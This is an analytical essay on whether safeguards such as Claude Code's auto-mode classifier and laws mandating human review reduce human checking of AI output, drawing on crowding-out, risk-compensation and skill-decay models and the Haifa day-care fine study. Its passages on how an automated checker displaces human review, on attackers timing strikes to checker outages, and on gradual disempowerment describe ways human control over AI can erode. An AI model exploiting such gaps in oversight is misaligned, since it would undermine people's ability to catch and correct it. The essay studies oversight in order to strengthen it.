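# Whether legal and technical safeguards weaken human checking of AI

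## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems make mistakes, and people protect themselves in part by reading what a system has produced, questioning it, and sometimes refusing to act on it. They also rely on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous outputs and laws that impose fines for causing harm or require a person to review certain decisions. Someone who knows that a filter is running, or that the law addresses a problem, may check the system's output less closely. When that happens, the gain from the safeguard comes with a loss in human checking. Economists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers have studied how large that loss is and whether it can exceed the gain, mostly separately and under different names.

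A change to Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the question. A coding agent is a program that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and command. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), this meant that a developer could not start a large task and walk away. In the new auto mode, a classifier handles most of those approvals. The classifier is a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous and blocks the dangerous ones. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

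Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* includes an interview with Kai, a developer who had been building a tool that sent sensitive actions to a person for review. He shelved it when auto mode arrived. He now uses auto mode for all his coding, keeps three or four sessions running at once, and says he will "just check in when I need to". For work that touches other teams, such as having the agent review a proposed code change on his behalf, he goes back to approving each step.

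Does the checker add to Kai's vigilance or replace it? For single commands it replaces it by design, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". The design does not determine how carefully Kai will still read the agent's plan, watch a session, interrupt it, or review the finished code, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic reported that users reject an agent's plan far more often than a single command, so people who approve commands with little thought may still think hard about other things. Two accounts of an earlier Anthropic study of its users differ in emphasis. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users do less step-by-step approval but interrupt more often when something looks wrong, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving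 in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they grant the agent more freedom and do not intervene much more often.

The old prompts did not guarantee attention either. Developers who face the same question all day stop reading it, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Any comparison has to start from the checking people actually did, which may have been poor.

Human checking means people inspecting, questioning or refusing what an AI system does, whether from habit, duty or self-interest. A safeguard is a technical device or legal rule meant to prevent harm. Technical devices include filters, classifiers and sandboxes, which seal a program off from the rest of a computer. Legal rules include fines, mandates and required reviews. Some safeguards work only through human checking. The approval prompt was one of these, and so is a law that requires a person to review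 an AI system's decisions. If people respond to such a law by reviewing carelessly, it fails to secure the checking it was meant to secure.

The net effect of a safeguard is the change in total harm prevented, counting both what the safeguard catches and any loss of human checking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent issues 100 equally dangerous commands. A developer who reads the prompts stops 30 of them, and a classifier alone would stop 80. If the developer keeps reading with the same care and catches 30% of the 20 commands that the classifier lets through, the two together stop 86. If the developer no longer reads the prompts, the total falls to 80, which is six fewer but still 50 more than with prompts alone.

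If a developer careful enough to stop 90 of the 100 commands unaided adds the classifier and gives up reading, the number stopped falls to 80. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The result also depends on what kind of mistake each checker misses, which the example leaves out by treating all 100 commands as interchangeable. A developer who knows which files a colleague still needs can catch errors that a classifier cannot recognise.

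### Why a new checker can change old habits

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig offered a general account of how one form of control affects another. *The New Chicago School* (1998) set out to combine economic accounts of regulation with accounts based on social norms, and *The Law of the Horse* (1999) described four constraints on behaviour: law, norms, markets and architecture. The state punishes people who break the law, communities disapprove of people who break norms, and markets set prices. Architecture is the physical world as people find it or have built it, such as a wall that blocks a snoop's view. Its counterpart in computing is software, which Lessig calls code. All four constraints apply to a smoker. The law forbids smoking on an aeroplane, passengers in a private car expect the smoker to ask first, cigarettes cost money, and nicotine makes them hard to give up. The constraints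 also apply to a developer using a coding agent. The approval prompt is architecture, the employer's security policy acts as law, the time spent clicking corresponds to the market constraint, and the feeling that a competent engineer reads a command before running it is a norm.

These constraints depend on one another, so a change in one can alter the rest, sometimes deliberately. A government that wants less smoking can tax cigarettes, pay for advertising that makes smoking disreputable, or make manufacturers cut the nicotine, and in each case the law works through another constraint. The change can also be a by-product. Lessig (2006), in *Code v2*, describes LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world whose members kept order by constantly policing one another. In 1993, after one member had abused others, the administrators introduced ballots, and any proposal with at least twice as many votes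 for as against became law. Lessig thought that the old norms would survive but that their standing had changed permanently, because members had previously had to persuade each other and now a majority could overrule a norm by voting. He admits to having romanticised the place, and one small community proves little. He also does not claim that law generally improves norms more often than it damages them.

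In auto mode, the chain might begin with the classifier removing most of the prompts, which lets a developer run several sessions at once, as Kai does. With four sessions running, nobody would have time to read every command. Eventually, without anyone deciding that checking is unimportant, the team would stop expecting anyone to have read the commands, and newcomers would never pick up the habit.

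*Regulation by Software* (2005), a reply to Lessig, treats software as a distinct kind of constraint, not a form of architecture, partly because users cannot ignore it and partly because it can fail suddenly. Sudden failure is a problem for human checking because a classifier, unlike most walls, can stop working overnight after a faulty update, and by then people may have lost the habit of reading commands.

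### Four routes to less checking

A safeguard could reduce checking in at least four ways, one of which is a fading norm. All of them have the same visible result, which is that a person checks less.

Some people check because they feel they ought to, and a safeguard may weaken that sense of duty. If a company tells its engineers that a classifier now handles security, an engineer may stop feeling that doing the job properly includes reading commands. The engineer would then check less even if the danger were as large as before.

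People may also take less care because carelessness has become less dangerous. This is called risk compensation. The engineer is still conscientious and skilled, but spends less time checking because a classifier will probably catch a mistake and there are other uses for the time.

Attention can fail without any such calculation. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency. Approval fatigue looks similar but comes from repeated requests, so removing the requests could end the fatigue and make complacency worse.

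Loss of skill through disuse is slower. An engineer who has not read commands closely for two years may fail to recognise a dangerous one, even if dutiful and alert, because they have lost verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check.

Writers often use "crowding out" for any of these. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. Participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The paper calls this "effort crowd-out", a term that does not specify why effort fell.

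The literature on motivation uses the term more narrowly. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) use "crowding out" for cases where an incentive weakens a person's social preferences, such as altruism, ethical commitment and pleasure in helping. The incentive then achieves less than one would expect from its effect on costs and benefits, and it can even backfire. Crowding in occurs when an incentive strengthens those motives. Their opening example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. He recalled that Friday meetings that ran late would resume on Saturday morning, and nobody objected, because everyone felt that they and their work were important. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared".

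The story suggests that pay had spoiled the staff's sense of importance. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that whoever called the Saturday meetings noticed that each one now cost money in overtime.

*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) provides a way to separate such explanations, based on whether a person's preferences have changed or only their incentives. When higher interest rates crowd out private investment, or government subsidies crowd out private donations, people respond to new incentives but their preferences stay the same. Frey and Jegen distinguish these cases from their own subject, in which an outside intervention changes what a person wants to do. By their test, only the weakened sense of duty is crowding out. Risk compensation is a response to a change in the consequences of carelessness. Complacency and loss of skill can occur without any change in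 what people want.

Crowding out in this sense applies less obviously to AI safeguards than the common usage implies. Frey and Jegen extend the theory from payments to rules and commands, and they expect people's own motivation to weaken when they feel controlled and strengthen when they feel supported. A legal duty to review an AI system's decisions clearly falls within the theory. A classifier is a harder case, because it acts on the AI agent and neither pays the developer nor gives the developer orders. Some developers will feel that it has taken a responsibility away from them, and others that it has relieved them of a chore. The nearest evidence from work with AI concerns effort, not checking. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* summarises experiments by Nikolova and colleagues, who found that people saw less meaning in a task and tried less hard when they thought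 AI had done the work.

The routes are difficult to separate because one safeguard can trigger several at once. The HBS AI Institute, a research centre at Harvard Business School, asks in a single question whether a "perfect" AI partner erodes the skills and the attention that oversight needs. One way to distinguish the routes is to imagine switching the safeguard off and telling everyone. A person who had relaxed because the danger was small now has good reason to resume checking, and an inattentive person has at least been warned. A person who has lost the skill needs practice first. It is uncertain whether a lost sense of duty would return. Frey and Jegen give the example of children whose parents pay them to mow the lawn and who afterwards will not do it for free.

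Whether less checking is a problem also depends on what caused it. A developer who checks less because the danger has actually shrunk may be making a sensible choice, but one who has lost the skill without noticing hasn't chosen to check less.

### Detecting errors and contesting decisions

Gradual disempowerment is a much larger worry than a developer's inattention, which mostly endangers the developer's own project. It is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI system seizing power, because firms and governments would each have reasons to hand over more of their work to AI until people could no longer steer the institutions they depend on.

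Kulveit and colleagues hold that institutions serve people partly because people staff them, so human checking matters to their argument. Officials use discretion in applying the law, and soldiers and police can question or refuse an order. A state that replaced them with AI would no longer need their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues add that if people tried to review the AI's decisions, the review might depend on still more AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is a critique of this scenario and a related one.

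Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies, including cultural norms that support human agency and laws that mandate human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. But if a mandate can weaken a norm, the two could partly work against each other.

Human checking includes two different acts, detecting errors and contesting decisions. Detecting an error means noticing that a system has failed at a task whose goal nobody disputes, as when an agent deletes the wrong files. It takes attention, skill and access to the evidence. Contesting a decision means challenging what an institution has decided, even when every system involved worked as intended. If a welfare official finds that the software misread an applicant's income, the official has detected an error that a better program might have caught. But the official might also decline to sign a decision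 because the rule, though correctly applied, will leave a family unable to pay its rent. An error detector would find nothing wrong in that case, because nothing has malfunctioned. To contest the decision, the official needs the authority to refuse, a superior who has to answer, and some protection against dismissal.

Error detection is much easier to study than refusal, because experimenters can plant an error and count who finds it, but they have no equally simple way to count the refusals that should have happened but did not. Yet one ability can decline while the other does not. Software that finds more errors than people do could leave every official's right to refuse intact, and might even give officials more time for hard cases. An official could also keep the right on paper but, after years of signing whatever the software produced, no longer know enough about the cases to see when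 to use it.

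## Models of how a safeguard could reduce human checking

Researchers have built formal models of three of the four ways a safeguard could reduce checking: a weakened sense of duty, risk compensation and loss of skill. The duty model comes from economic experiments on cooperation and the risk compensation model from road safety, so both need some adapting before they apply to people who check AI. The skill model deals directly with automated checkers.

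### Motivation

Economists usually assume, often implicitly, that a bonus affects a dutiful engineer in the same way as an indifferent one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this assumption separability and model what happens when it fails. An incentive has a direct effect through the costs and benefits of an action. It may also have an indirect effect through the person's values, which is called crowding out when it is negative.

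In their model, people put effort into something that helps others until a little more effort would cost them more than it is worth to them. Its worth to them has three parts:

own gain + incentive + values × (1 + c + m × incentive)

The term c is the change in values caused by the presence of an incentive, whatever its size. The term m is the further change per unit of incentive. Neither applies when there is no incentive.

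Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful reading is worth 5 to an engineer for selfish reasons and 10 as a matter of duty, for a total of 15. The company then offers a bonus. In categorical crowding out, the existence of a bonus reduces the sense of duty (c is negative). If it cuts duty by 30%, to 7, a bonus of 2 brings the total to 14, below the original 15, while a bonus of 6 brings it to 18. In marginal crowding out, the reduction grows with the bonus (m is negative). If each unit of bonus removes half a unit of duty, a bonus of 6 again gives 18, but even a small bonus raises the total. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call crowding out strong when the total effect of the bonus is negative, as with the bonus of 2 in the categorical case.

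The bonus of 6 raised the engineer's motivation from 15 to 18, but the total would have been 21 if values and incentives had simply added up. So an incentive can raise motivation overall and still crowd some out. The same applies to laws about AI. With ordinary crowding out, a fine for careless approval still improves checking, but by less than the legislature hoped. Only strong crowding out leaves people checking less than they did before.

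Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate both terms by reanalysing an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala. German students contributed an average of 37 units to a group project, where purely selfish players would have contributed 25. The experimenters then offered a bonus to the highest contributor. A low bonus made no significant difference, but a high bonus raised contributions to 53, barely above the 50 that selfish players would have given for the same bonus. From these averages, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes calculate that the presence of a bonus removed 21% of the contributions due to values, and that each further unit of bonus had 26% less effect than it should have had. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the calculation assumes a straight-line response between only two bonus levels.

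Because c and m multiply a person's existing values, the potential loss is largest for people with the strongest values. Several experiments in the survey found this pattern. A rule aimed at careless reviewers might therefore reduce checking most among conscientious reviewers, who were doing most of it.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe four ways an incentive could change people's values. The first is by giving them information about whoever imposes it. In a game that Fehr and Rockenbach ran with German students, an "investor" sent money to a "trustee", the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee chose how much to return. Some investors could threaten a fine for returning too little. Trustees returned less to investors who made the threat and more to those who could have made it but didn't. An engineer whose employer starts fining people for approving work they haven't read may likewise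 conclude that the employer expects negligence. People can also learn from a penalty that the consequences of misconduct are mild. Gneezy and Rustichini use this to explain why parents at Israeli day-care centres came late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

Through framing, an incentive may suggest what kind of situation people are in, and so whether morality applies to it. This doesn't depend on their opinion of the rule-maker. Researchers had people in fifteen societies divide a sum of money with a passive recipient, first freely and then with an onlooker who could fine them for being stingy. The threat of a fine raised offers significantly in only two societies and lowered them in four. Followers of Islam or Christianity gave 23% more than people outside the world religions when dividing the money freely, but this difference almost vanished when the onlooker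 was present. The fine apparently made people see the division as a matter of calculation.

People may also resent losing autonomy, a reaction that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call control aversion. Rewards, close supervision and arbitrary deadlines can all spoil an activity that someone used to enjoy. Children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but their rate of helping fell by 40% after experimenters rewarded them with a toy.

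The remaining mechanism is slower and concerns how people learn values. In a model by Hwang and Bowles, people tend to adopt the values that seem common around them. When an incentive is in force, generous acts look self-interested, so people underestimate how many others are public-spirited, and fewer become public-spirited themselves. For example, a new engineer who sees colleagues reading every command under threat of a fine could not tell that some of them would do so without the fine.

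Learned values should outlast the incentive that shaped them. The other mechanisms work through signals about the present situation, so their effects should reverse when the situation changes. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare this to moving to Italy and eating more pasta. Someone who keeps eating it after returning home has acquired a taste for it and was not just fitting in. In one Swiss experiment, students who had played under an incentive scheme contributed 26% less after it was withdrawn than students who had never played under it. This is consistent with a change in values, although Bowles and Polanía-Reyes concede that a few hours in a laboratory cannot establish one.

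Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), explain how an incentive can weaken a motive without changing anyone's underlying values. People do good partly because they care, partly for material gain, and partly to be seen as caring and not greedy. Onlookers see only the deed and have to guess the mix of motives. A large contribution is good evidence of altruism when it is unpaid, but payment weakens that evidence because the contributor may want the money.

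Bénabou and Tirole treat guessing why someone contributed as a problem of extracting a signal from noise. If altruism and love of money are unrelated in the population, the weight an onlooker should give to altruism in explaining a contribution is 1/(1 + y²θ²), where y is the rate of payment and θ measures how much people vary in their love of money relative to how much they vary in their altruism. With θ equal to 1, the weight is 1 when there is no payment, one half at a payment of 1, and one fifth at a payment of 2. As the weight falls, contributing does less for a person's reputation. If people care enough about their reputation, raising the payment lowers total contributions over some range of payments. Above that range, contributions rise again. The same reasoning applies to fines.

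Bénabou and Tirole find support for their model in a Swedish experiment with 238 potential blood donors. A payment of about $7 cut the share of women willing to donate from 52% to 30%, and the option of giving the money to charity restored it to 53%. The share of men willing to donate rose slightly when they were paid, but not significantly. The model fits these results if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, which Bénabou and Tirole assume.

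Most checking of AI output is unobserved, so reputation among colleagues may matter little. But Bénabou and Tirole note that their equations for reputation also describe self-image, because people remember their actions better than their motives. A reviewer who reads every file because the law requires it has less reason to see themselves as the kind of person who reads every file.

A classifier changes how much an hour of checking achieves. It doesn't reward or punish anyone for checking, so the incentive term in the equation stays at zero.

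### Precaution

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less safely. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea to Lave and Weber in 1970 and credits Peltzman with developing it more fully. Peltzman supposed that drivers choose how hard to drive, which he called driving intensity. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), he hypothesised that a wish to earn more raises intensity and the expected loss from a crash lowers it. A seat belt reduces that expected loss, so the driver has less reason to drive slowly.

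The logic carries over to a developer who reviews an agent's code. Suppose that each minute of reading costs the developer 1 unit, that an error which gets through costs 100, and that the chance of missing one after x minutes is 1/(1 + x). The developer wants to minimise time plus expected loss:

x + 100/(1 + x)

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than 1. That holds up to nine minutes, when the chance of a miss is 10% and the expected loss is 10.

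A sandbox that prevents three quarters of the damage would reduce the loss from an error to 25. Each minute of reading would then prevent only a quarter as much loss as before, so the developer's best choice would drop from nine minutes to four. The chance of a miss would double to 20%, but the expected loss would still fall from 10 to 5 because each miss would do much less damage. If the developer kept reading for nine minutes, the expected loss would fall to 2.5. Reading for four minutes therefore gives up a third of the sandbox's possible reduction in expected loss, but it saves five minutes and leaves the developer better off overall.

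How much of a safeguard's benefit people give up by checking less depends on how quickly further reading becomes less useful. If every extra minute removed the same proportion of the remaining errors, the developer would cut back until the expected loss returned to its original level. The loss can also rise above that level. Suppose a complete review takes 20 minutes and finds every error, and the chance of a miss is the square of the fraction left unread. The developer would then read for 18 minutes without the sandbox and 12 with it, and the expected loss would rise from 1 to 4. The choice is still rational, because the six minutes saved are worth more to the developer than the three units of extra loss.

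So the theory establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman similarly says that his critics accept the idea of an offsetting response but dispute its size in particular cases. He also calls his 1975 study, which found no net benefit to drivers from the first American car safety rules, "a primitive piece of work".

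When the theory is applied to AI, it matters who bears the loss and whether the safeguard lowers the return to care. If the sandbox protects the developer's computer but not the customers who will use the code, the customers are exposed to twice as many errors. Some safeguards also do not lower the return to care. For example, a tool that picks out the five most suspicious commands in a hundred makes each minute of reading more productive, so a sensible developer might read more.

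*The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), by the psychologist Gerald Wilde, makes the much stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational safety, compares this target level of risk to the setting of a thermostat. According to the theory, people compare the danger they perceive with the danger they accept, and take more or less care until the two match. Opening a window changes the temperature only for a while, and a safer road or a better brake would likewise reduce accidents only until people noticed and adjusted. A lasting reduction would require changing the target itself, for example by rewarding accident-free work.

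The theory concerns accidents per hour or per head, not per task. The ILO Encyclopaedia accepts that safety devices may reduce accidents per kilometre, because people use the added safety to travel further or faster. By the same reasoning, a developer with a good classifier would, for example, run four agent sessions instead of one, and have as many damaging errors per working day as before but fewer per command.

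Wilde's thermostat model also depends on people perceiving risk accurately. If they consistently underestimate a risk, the theory allows the actual risk to stay above their target. Drivers hear about crashes, but a subtle software flaw may go unnoticed for years, and a developer who never learns of it cannot adjust to it. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect people to correct an excess of AI errors than an excess of road deaths.

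The idea of a fixed target also fits poorly with the encyclopaedia's definition of the target as the level of risk at which people get the most overall benefit. Under that definition, a device that changes how much people must give up to be safer should move the target, as the sandbox did in the first example, where the developer chose an expected loss of 10 without it and 5 with it. Weighing benefits against drawbacks can produce complete compensation, but only if care and errors are related in a particular way.

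### Skill

These examples assume that the developer could go back to reading for nine minutes at any time and catch as much as before. Gan and Gan (2026) drop that assumption in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They model an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker and gradually lose the ability to check without practice or training.

They measure the ability with a standard quantity from signal detection theory. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, the proportion of sound work that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

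d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. For a reviewer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of sound work, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′, the first minus the second, is 1.645. A reviewer who rejects faulty and sound work equally often has a d′ of zero.

When sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their sensitivities (d′) add up. In the model, d′² is the sum of what an untrained person could detect, what specialist skill adds, and what the checker adds. For one simulated organisation, these are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its staff catch 50.0% of errors without the checker (d′² = 2.71) and 91.1% with it (d′² = 8.96).

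The model adds the reviewer's skill to the checker's contribution, and extra evidence normally improves detection less when there is already plenty. Under the model's formula, one unit of skill raises an untrained reviewer's detection rate from about 13% to 30% without a checker. With a checker that contributes 6.25 to the total, the same unit raises the rate from about 82% to 86%, and with one that contributes 16, the gain is about a quarter of a percentage point. An organisation that pays for training by the unit will therefore buy less of it when it has a checker.

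Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each organisation loses 15% of its skill per period unless it replaces what it loses, and its checker is unavailable 20% of the time, in long outages. The table gives the results for an outage after a long period of normal operation.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker working | Caught at start of outage | Caught after 5 periods | Caught after 10 periods |
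|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker begins an outage with staff who are not much better than untrained people. Its managers have not been complacent. They foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors, but still find it cheapest to let skills decline. An organisation that bore only 30% of the harm would let them decline further. With the intermediate checker, its staff would catch 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50% if it bore all the harm.

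Yet over a long run of normal periods and outages, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors, 8.8% against 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. These averages assume that errors are no more frequent during outages, but they might well be if a single change both disables the checker and introduces mistakes. With each organisation's miss rates held fixed, the advantage would disappear if about 40% of errors fell in outages instead of 20%. Gan and Gan point out that an attacker able to choose the moment would strike at the start of an outage.

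The parameters are illustrative, so the percentages show what could happen and are not forecasts. Gan and Gan cite data on airline pilots and doctors performing colonoscopies as evidence that people get worse at working unaided when they routinely use automation, but they acknowledge that the data do not isolate the mechanism in their model.

A better checker can make skill more valuable, as when a tool gives an expert more to interpret. This can also happen within the model when the limit on false alarms is very strict. A reviewer who may almost never raise a false alarm needs overwhelming evidence before objecting, so a little evidence has almost no effect on its own, but adding a little more can help a lot. Gan and Gan show that this is possible only when the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3% and fewer than half of errors are caught. Even then, improving the checker reduces investment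 in skill if the checker and an untrained person would together catch at least half the errors.

Instead of accepting the cheapest level of skill, an organisation could also require staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this requirement adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Another option is for staff to reject more work during an outage. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker catches 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage, without additional training.

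### The break-even point

The same calculation shows whether a decline in human checking outweighs the safeguard's benefit, whatever caused the decline. Suppose people alone catch 60 of every 100 equally harmful errors and a safeguard catches 30. People then need to find 30 of the remaining 70 to match their old total. If they find less than about 43% of them, the combination is worse than people alone.

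Suppose people alone catch a share H of errors and the safeguard catches a share S. The break-even rate is the share of the remaining errors that people must catch to keep the total caught from falling, and it equals (H − S)/(1 − S). If H is 60% and the safeguard catches 50%, people need to catch only 20% of what remains. If the safeguard catches 60% or more, they could stop checking without lowering the total. For the same loss of vigilance, a weak safeguard that people trust is therefore more dangerous than a strong one. Wilde's theory, if it applied to errors per task, would predict that people catch remaining errors at exactly the break-even rate.

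The margin between 60% and the break-even rate of 43% assumes that people who stay equally careful would still catch 60% of the errors the safeguard leaves. They would if the safeguard caught easy and hard errors alike. But errors that are easy for a classifier are often easy for people too, so the remaining errors tend to be harder for people to catch. Careful people would then catch less than 60% of them, which leaves a smaller margin above 43%.

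| Which 30 errors the safeguard catches | Careful people's catches among the 70 left | Total caught | Share of those catches people can lose before the total falls below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only errors people would have caught | 30 (43%) | 60 | None |
| A random selection | 42 (60%) | 72 | 29% |
| Only errors people would have missed | 60 (86%) | 90 | 50% |

In the top row, the safeguard adds nothing even when people stay fully alert, and any relaxation lets more errors through. In the bottom row, people could miss half of the errors they would otherwise still catch before the safeguard did net harm. Someone choosing a safeguard should therefore ask which errors it catches as well as how many.

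Shared errors also undermine the skill model's additive formula. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. To test the formula, they propose measuring d′² for people alone, the checker alone, and people using the checker. If the checker reports a graded score and the third value is less than the sum of the first two, either the two sources of evidence overlap or people are not fully using the checker's evidence, perhaps because they simply defer to it.

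### Telling the models apart

Nobody designed these models as competing explanations, and the predictions below are inferences from them. The most useful predictions are about what happens when a safeguard goes away.

If a company openly switches off its classifier, reading times and d′ should show whether people had been taking less care or had lost skill. Under the precaution model, both measures return to their old levels almost at once. If people have lost skill, reading times may recover while d′ starts low and rises only with practice.

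If the company instead abolishes a fine for careless approval, the motivation model predicts different effects on two groups of engineers. Those who took the fine as a sign that checking was a matter of calculation rather than duty should recover their sense of duty. Those who learned the job under the fine may never have developed a sense of duty, and could check less than engineers who had never faced a fine. The information mechanism predicts a result between these two, because abolishing the fine may not convince engineers that their employer trusts them after all.

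Misleading people about a safeguard would also separate precaution from skill. People who weigh the effort of checking against its benefits respond to the protection they believe they have. They should check less when they hear of a new classifier, even if it does nothing, and should not react to a classifier being secretly shut down until errors begin to surface. Skill depends on practice, so it would decline only if people responded to the announcement by checking less for long enough to get out of practice.

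The effect of a safeguard's size also differs between the models. Under the precaution model, a trivial safeguard should reduce care only slightly, and increasing the loss from an error should restore care. Categorical crowding out implies that a token fine could damage people's sense of duty as much as a heavy one, with much less deterrence to offset the damage. Crowding out should be greatest among people who checked because they felt a duty to, and risk compensation among those whom the safeguard protects from loss.

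It is hardest to diagnose why people keep missing errors long after the safeguard is gone, because either lost values or lost skill could be the cause. An experimenter could plant errors in the work and offer a large reward for each one found, with a penalty for false alarms. People who had only stopped caring should improve immediately, while people who had lost the skill would probably read for longer, but their sensitivity to errors (d′) would hardly change.

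## The Israeli day-care fine and attempts to reproduce it

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known case of a penalty that backfired. When day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the fine ended. If people who check AI reacted the same way, a law that fined careless approval would reduce checking, and repealing the law would not bring it back. How seriously to take that risk depends on how reliable the result is and why the parents behaved as they did.

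### The 1998 experiment

The two economists studied ten private centres in one part of Haifa between January and June 1998. Each centre had about 34 children and closed at four in the afternoon. The contract with parents stated the closing time but not what would happen if they were late. When a parent was late, a teacher stayed with the child. The teachers took turns doing this as part of their job.

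For four weeks the researchers only recorded how many parents were late. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice on their bulletin boards announcing a fine of 10 shekels for collecting a child after ten past four. The other four centres never introduced a fine. The owner would add the fine to the monthly bill. It was about $2.70, roughly what a babysitter earned in half an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

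The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the figures Gneezy and Rustichini published for each centre.

| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

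Most parents were punctual throughout. Assuming every child attended five days a week, late pickups in the six centres rose from about 5% of all pickups to about 11%.

After the fine began, lateness rose by at least 70% in all six centres that had it, while none of the other four had an increase of even one late pickup a week. If the fine had made no difference, a random draw of six of the ten centres would select the six with the largest increases only once in 210 times.

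The rise took several weeks. In the first week of the fine, late pickups averaged 6.5 per centre, less than before, and they fell in four of the six centres. By the fourth week the average had reached 17. It was 18.5 from then until the fine ended and 18.7 afterwards, so it barely changed when the fine was dropped. The table's figure of 16.4 is lower because it includes the early weeks.

### Why the parents came later

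Gneezy and Rustichini base their main explanation on the fact that the contract did not specify a penalty for lateness. Parents knew from experience that little happened to someone who was occasionally late, but they did not know what would happen to someone who was often late. The owner might conceivably refuse to keep the child. When she announced a fine of 10 shekels, parents inferred that this was the worst she would do.

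"A Fine Is a Price" sketches a game to show why perfectly selfish parents could come later once a fine is introduced. An owner is either severe and can expel a child, or mild and can only impose a fine. Parents cannot tell which she is and consider both equally likely, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither kind of owner would find it worth acting. If the owner then introduces a fine, she reveals that she is mild, since a severe owner would have expelled someone. Parents value the extra time more than the fine, so they come as late as they like. They continue after the fine is withdrawn because they still know that she is mild.

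Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra half-hour is worth 15 shekels to a parent and that losing the day-care place would cost 2,000. If one more late pickup carries a 1% chance of expulsion, its expected cost is 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. Once the parent is sure that the only penalty is a 10-shekel fine, being late is worthwhile. It remains worthwhile after the fine ends, because being late then costs nothing.

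The better-known explanation is that the fine led parents to treat lateness as something they could buy, rather than punctuality as a duty. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, compares lateness under the fine to vegetables or ice cream, which anyone can buy. Gneezy and Rustichini offer a version of this too. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher as a kind person whose patience they should not abuse, and afterwards as someone providing a service at a price.

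The purchase explanation accounts more easily for the rise in lateness than for its persistence after the fine ended. Once parents no longer paid, waiting with a child should have become a favour again. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that using three norms to explain three facts may not look like good method. They find some support in another of their experiments, in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those told nothing about payment for answers, so a tiny price had a different effect from no price.

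They concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation. The gradual rise seems to fit the information explanation somewhat better, because parents would need a few weeks to test the owner's patience. But a change in how parents saw the teacher could also have spread slowly as they talked to one another.

If the information explanation is right, the parents' values did not change. They had been punctual partly out of caution, and the fine gave them less reason to be cautious. Under Frey and Jegen's test, crowding out requires a change in people's preferences, so the most famous example of it would not qualify.

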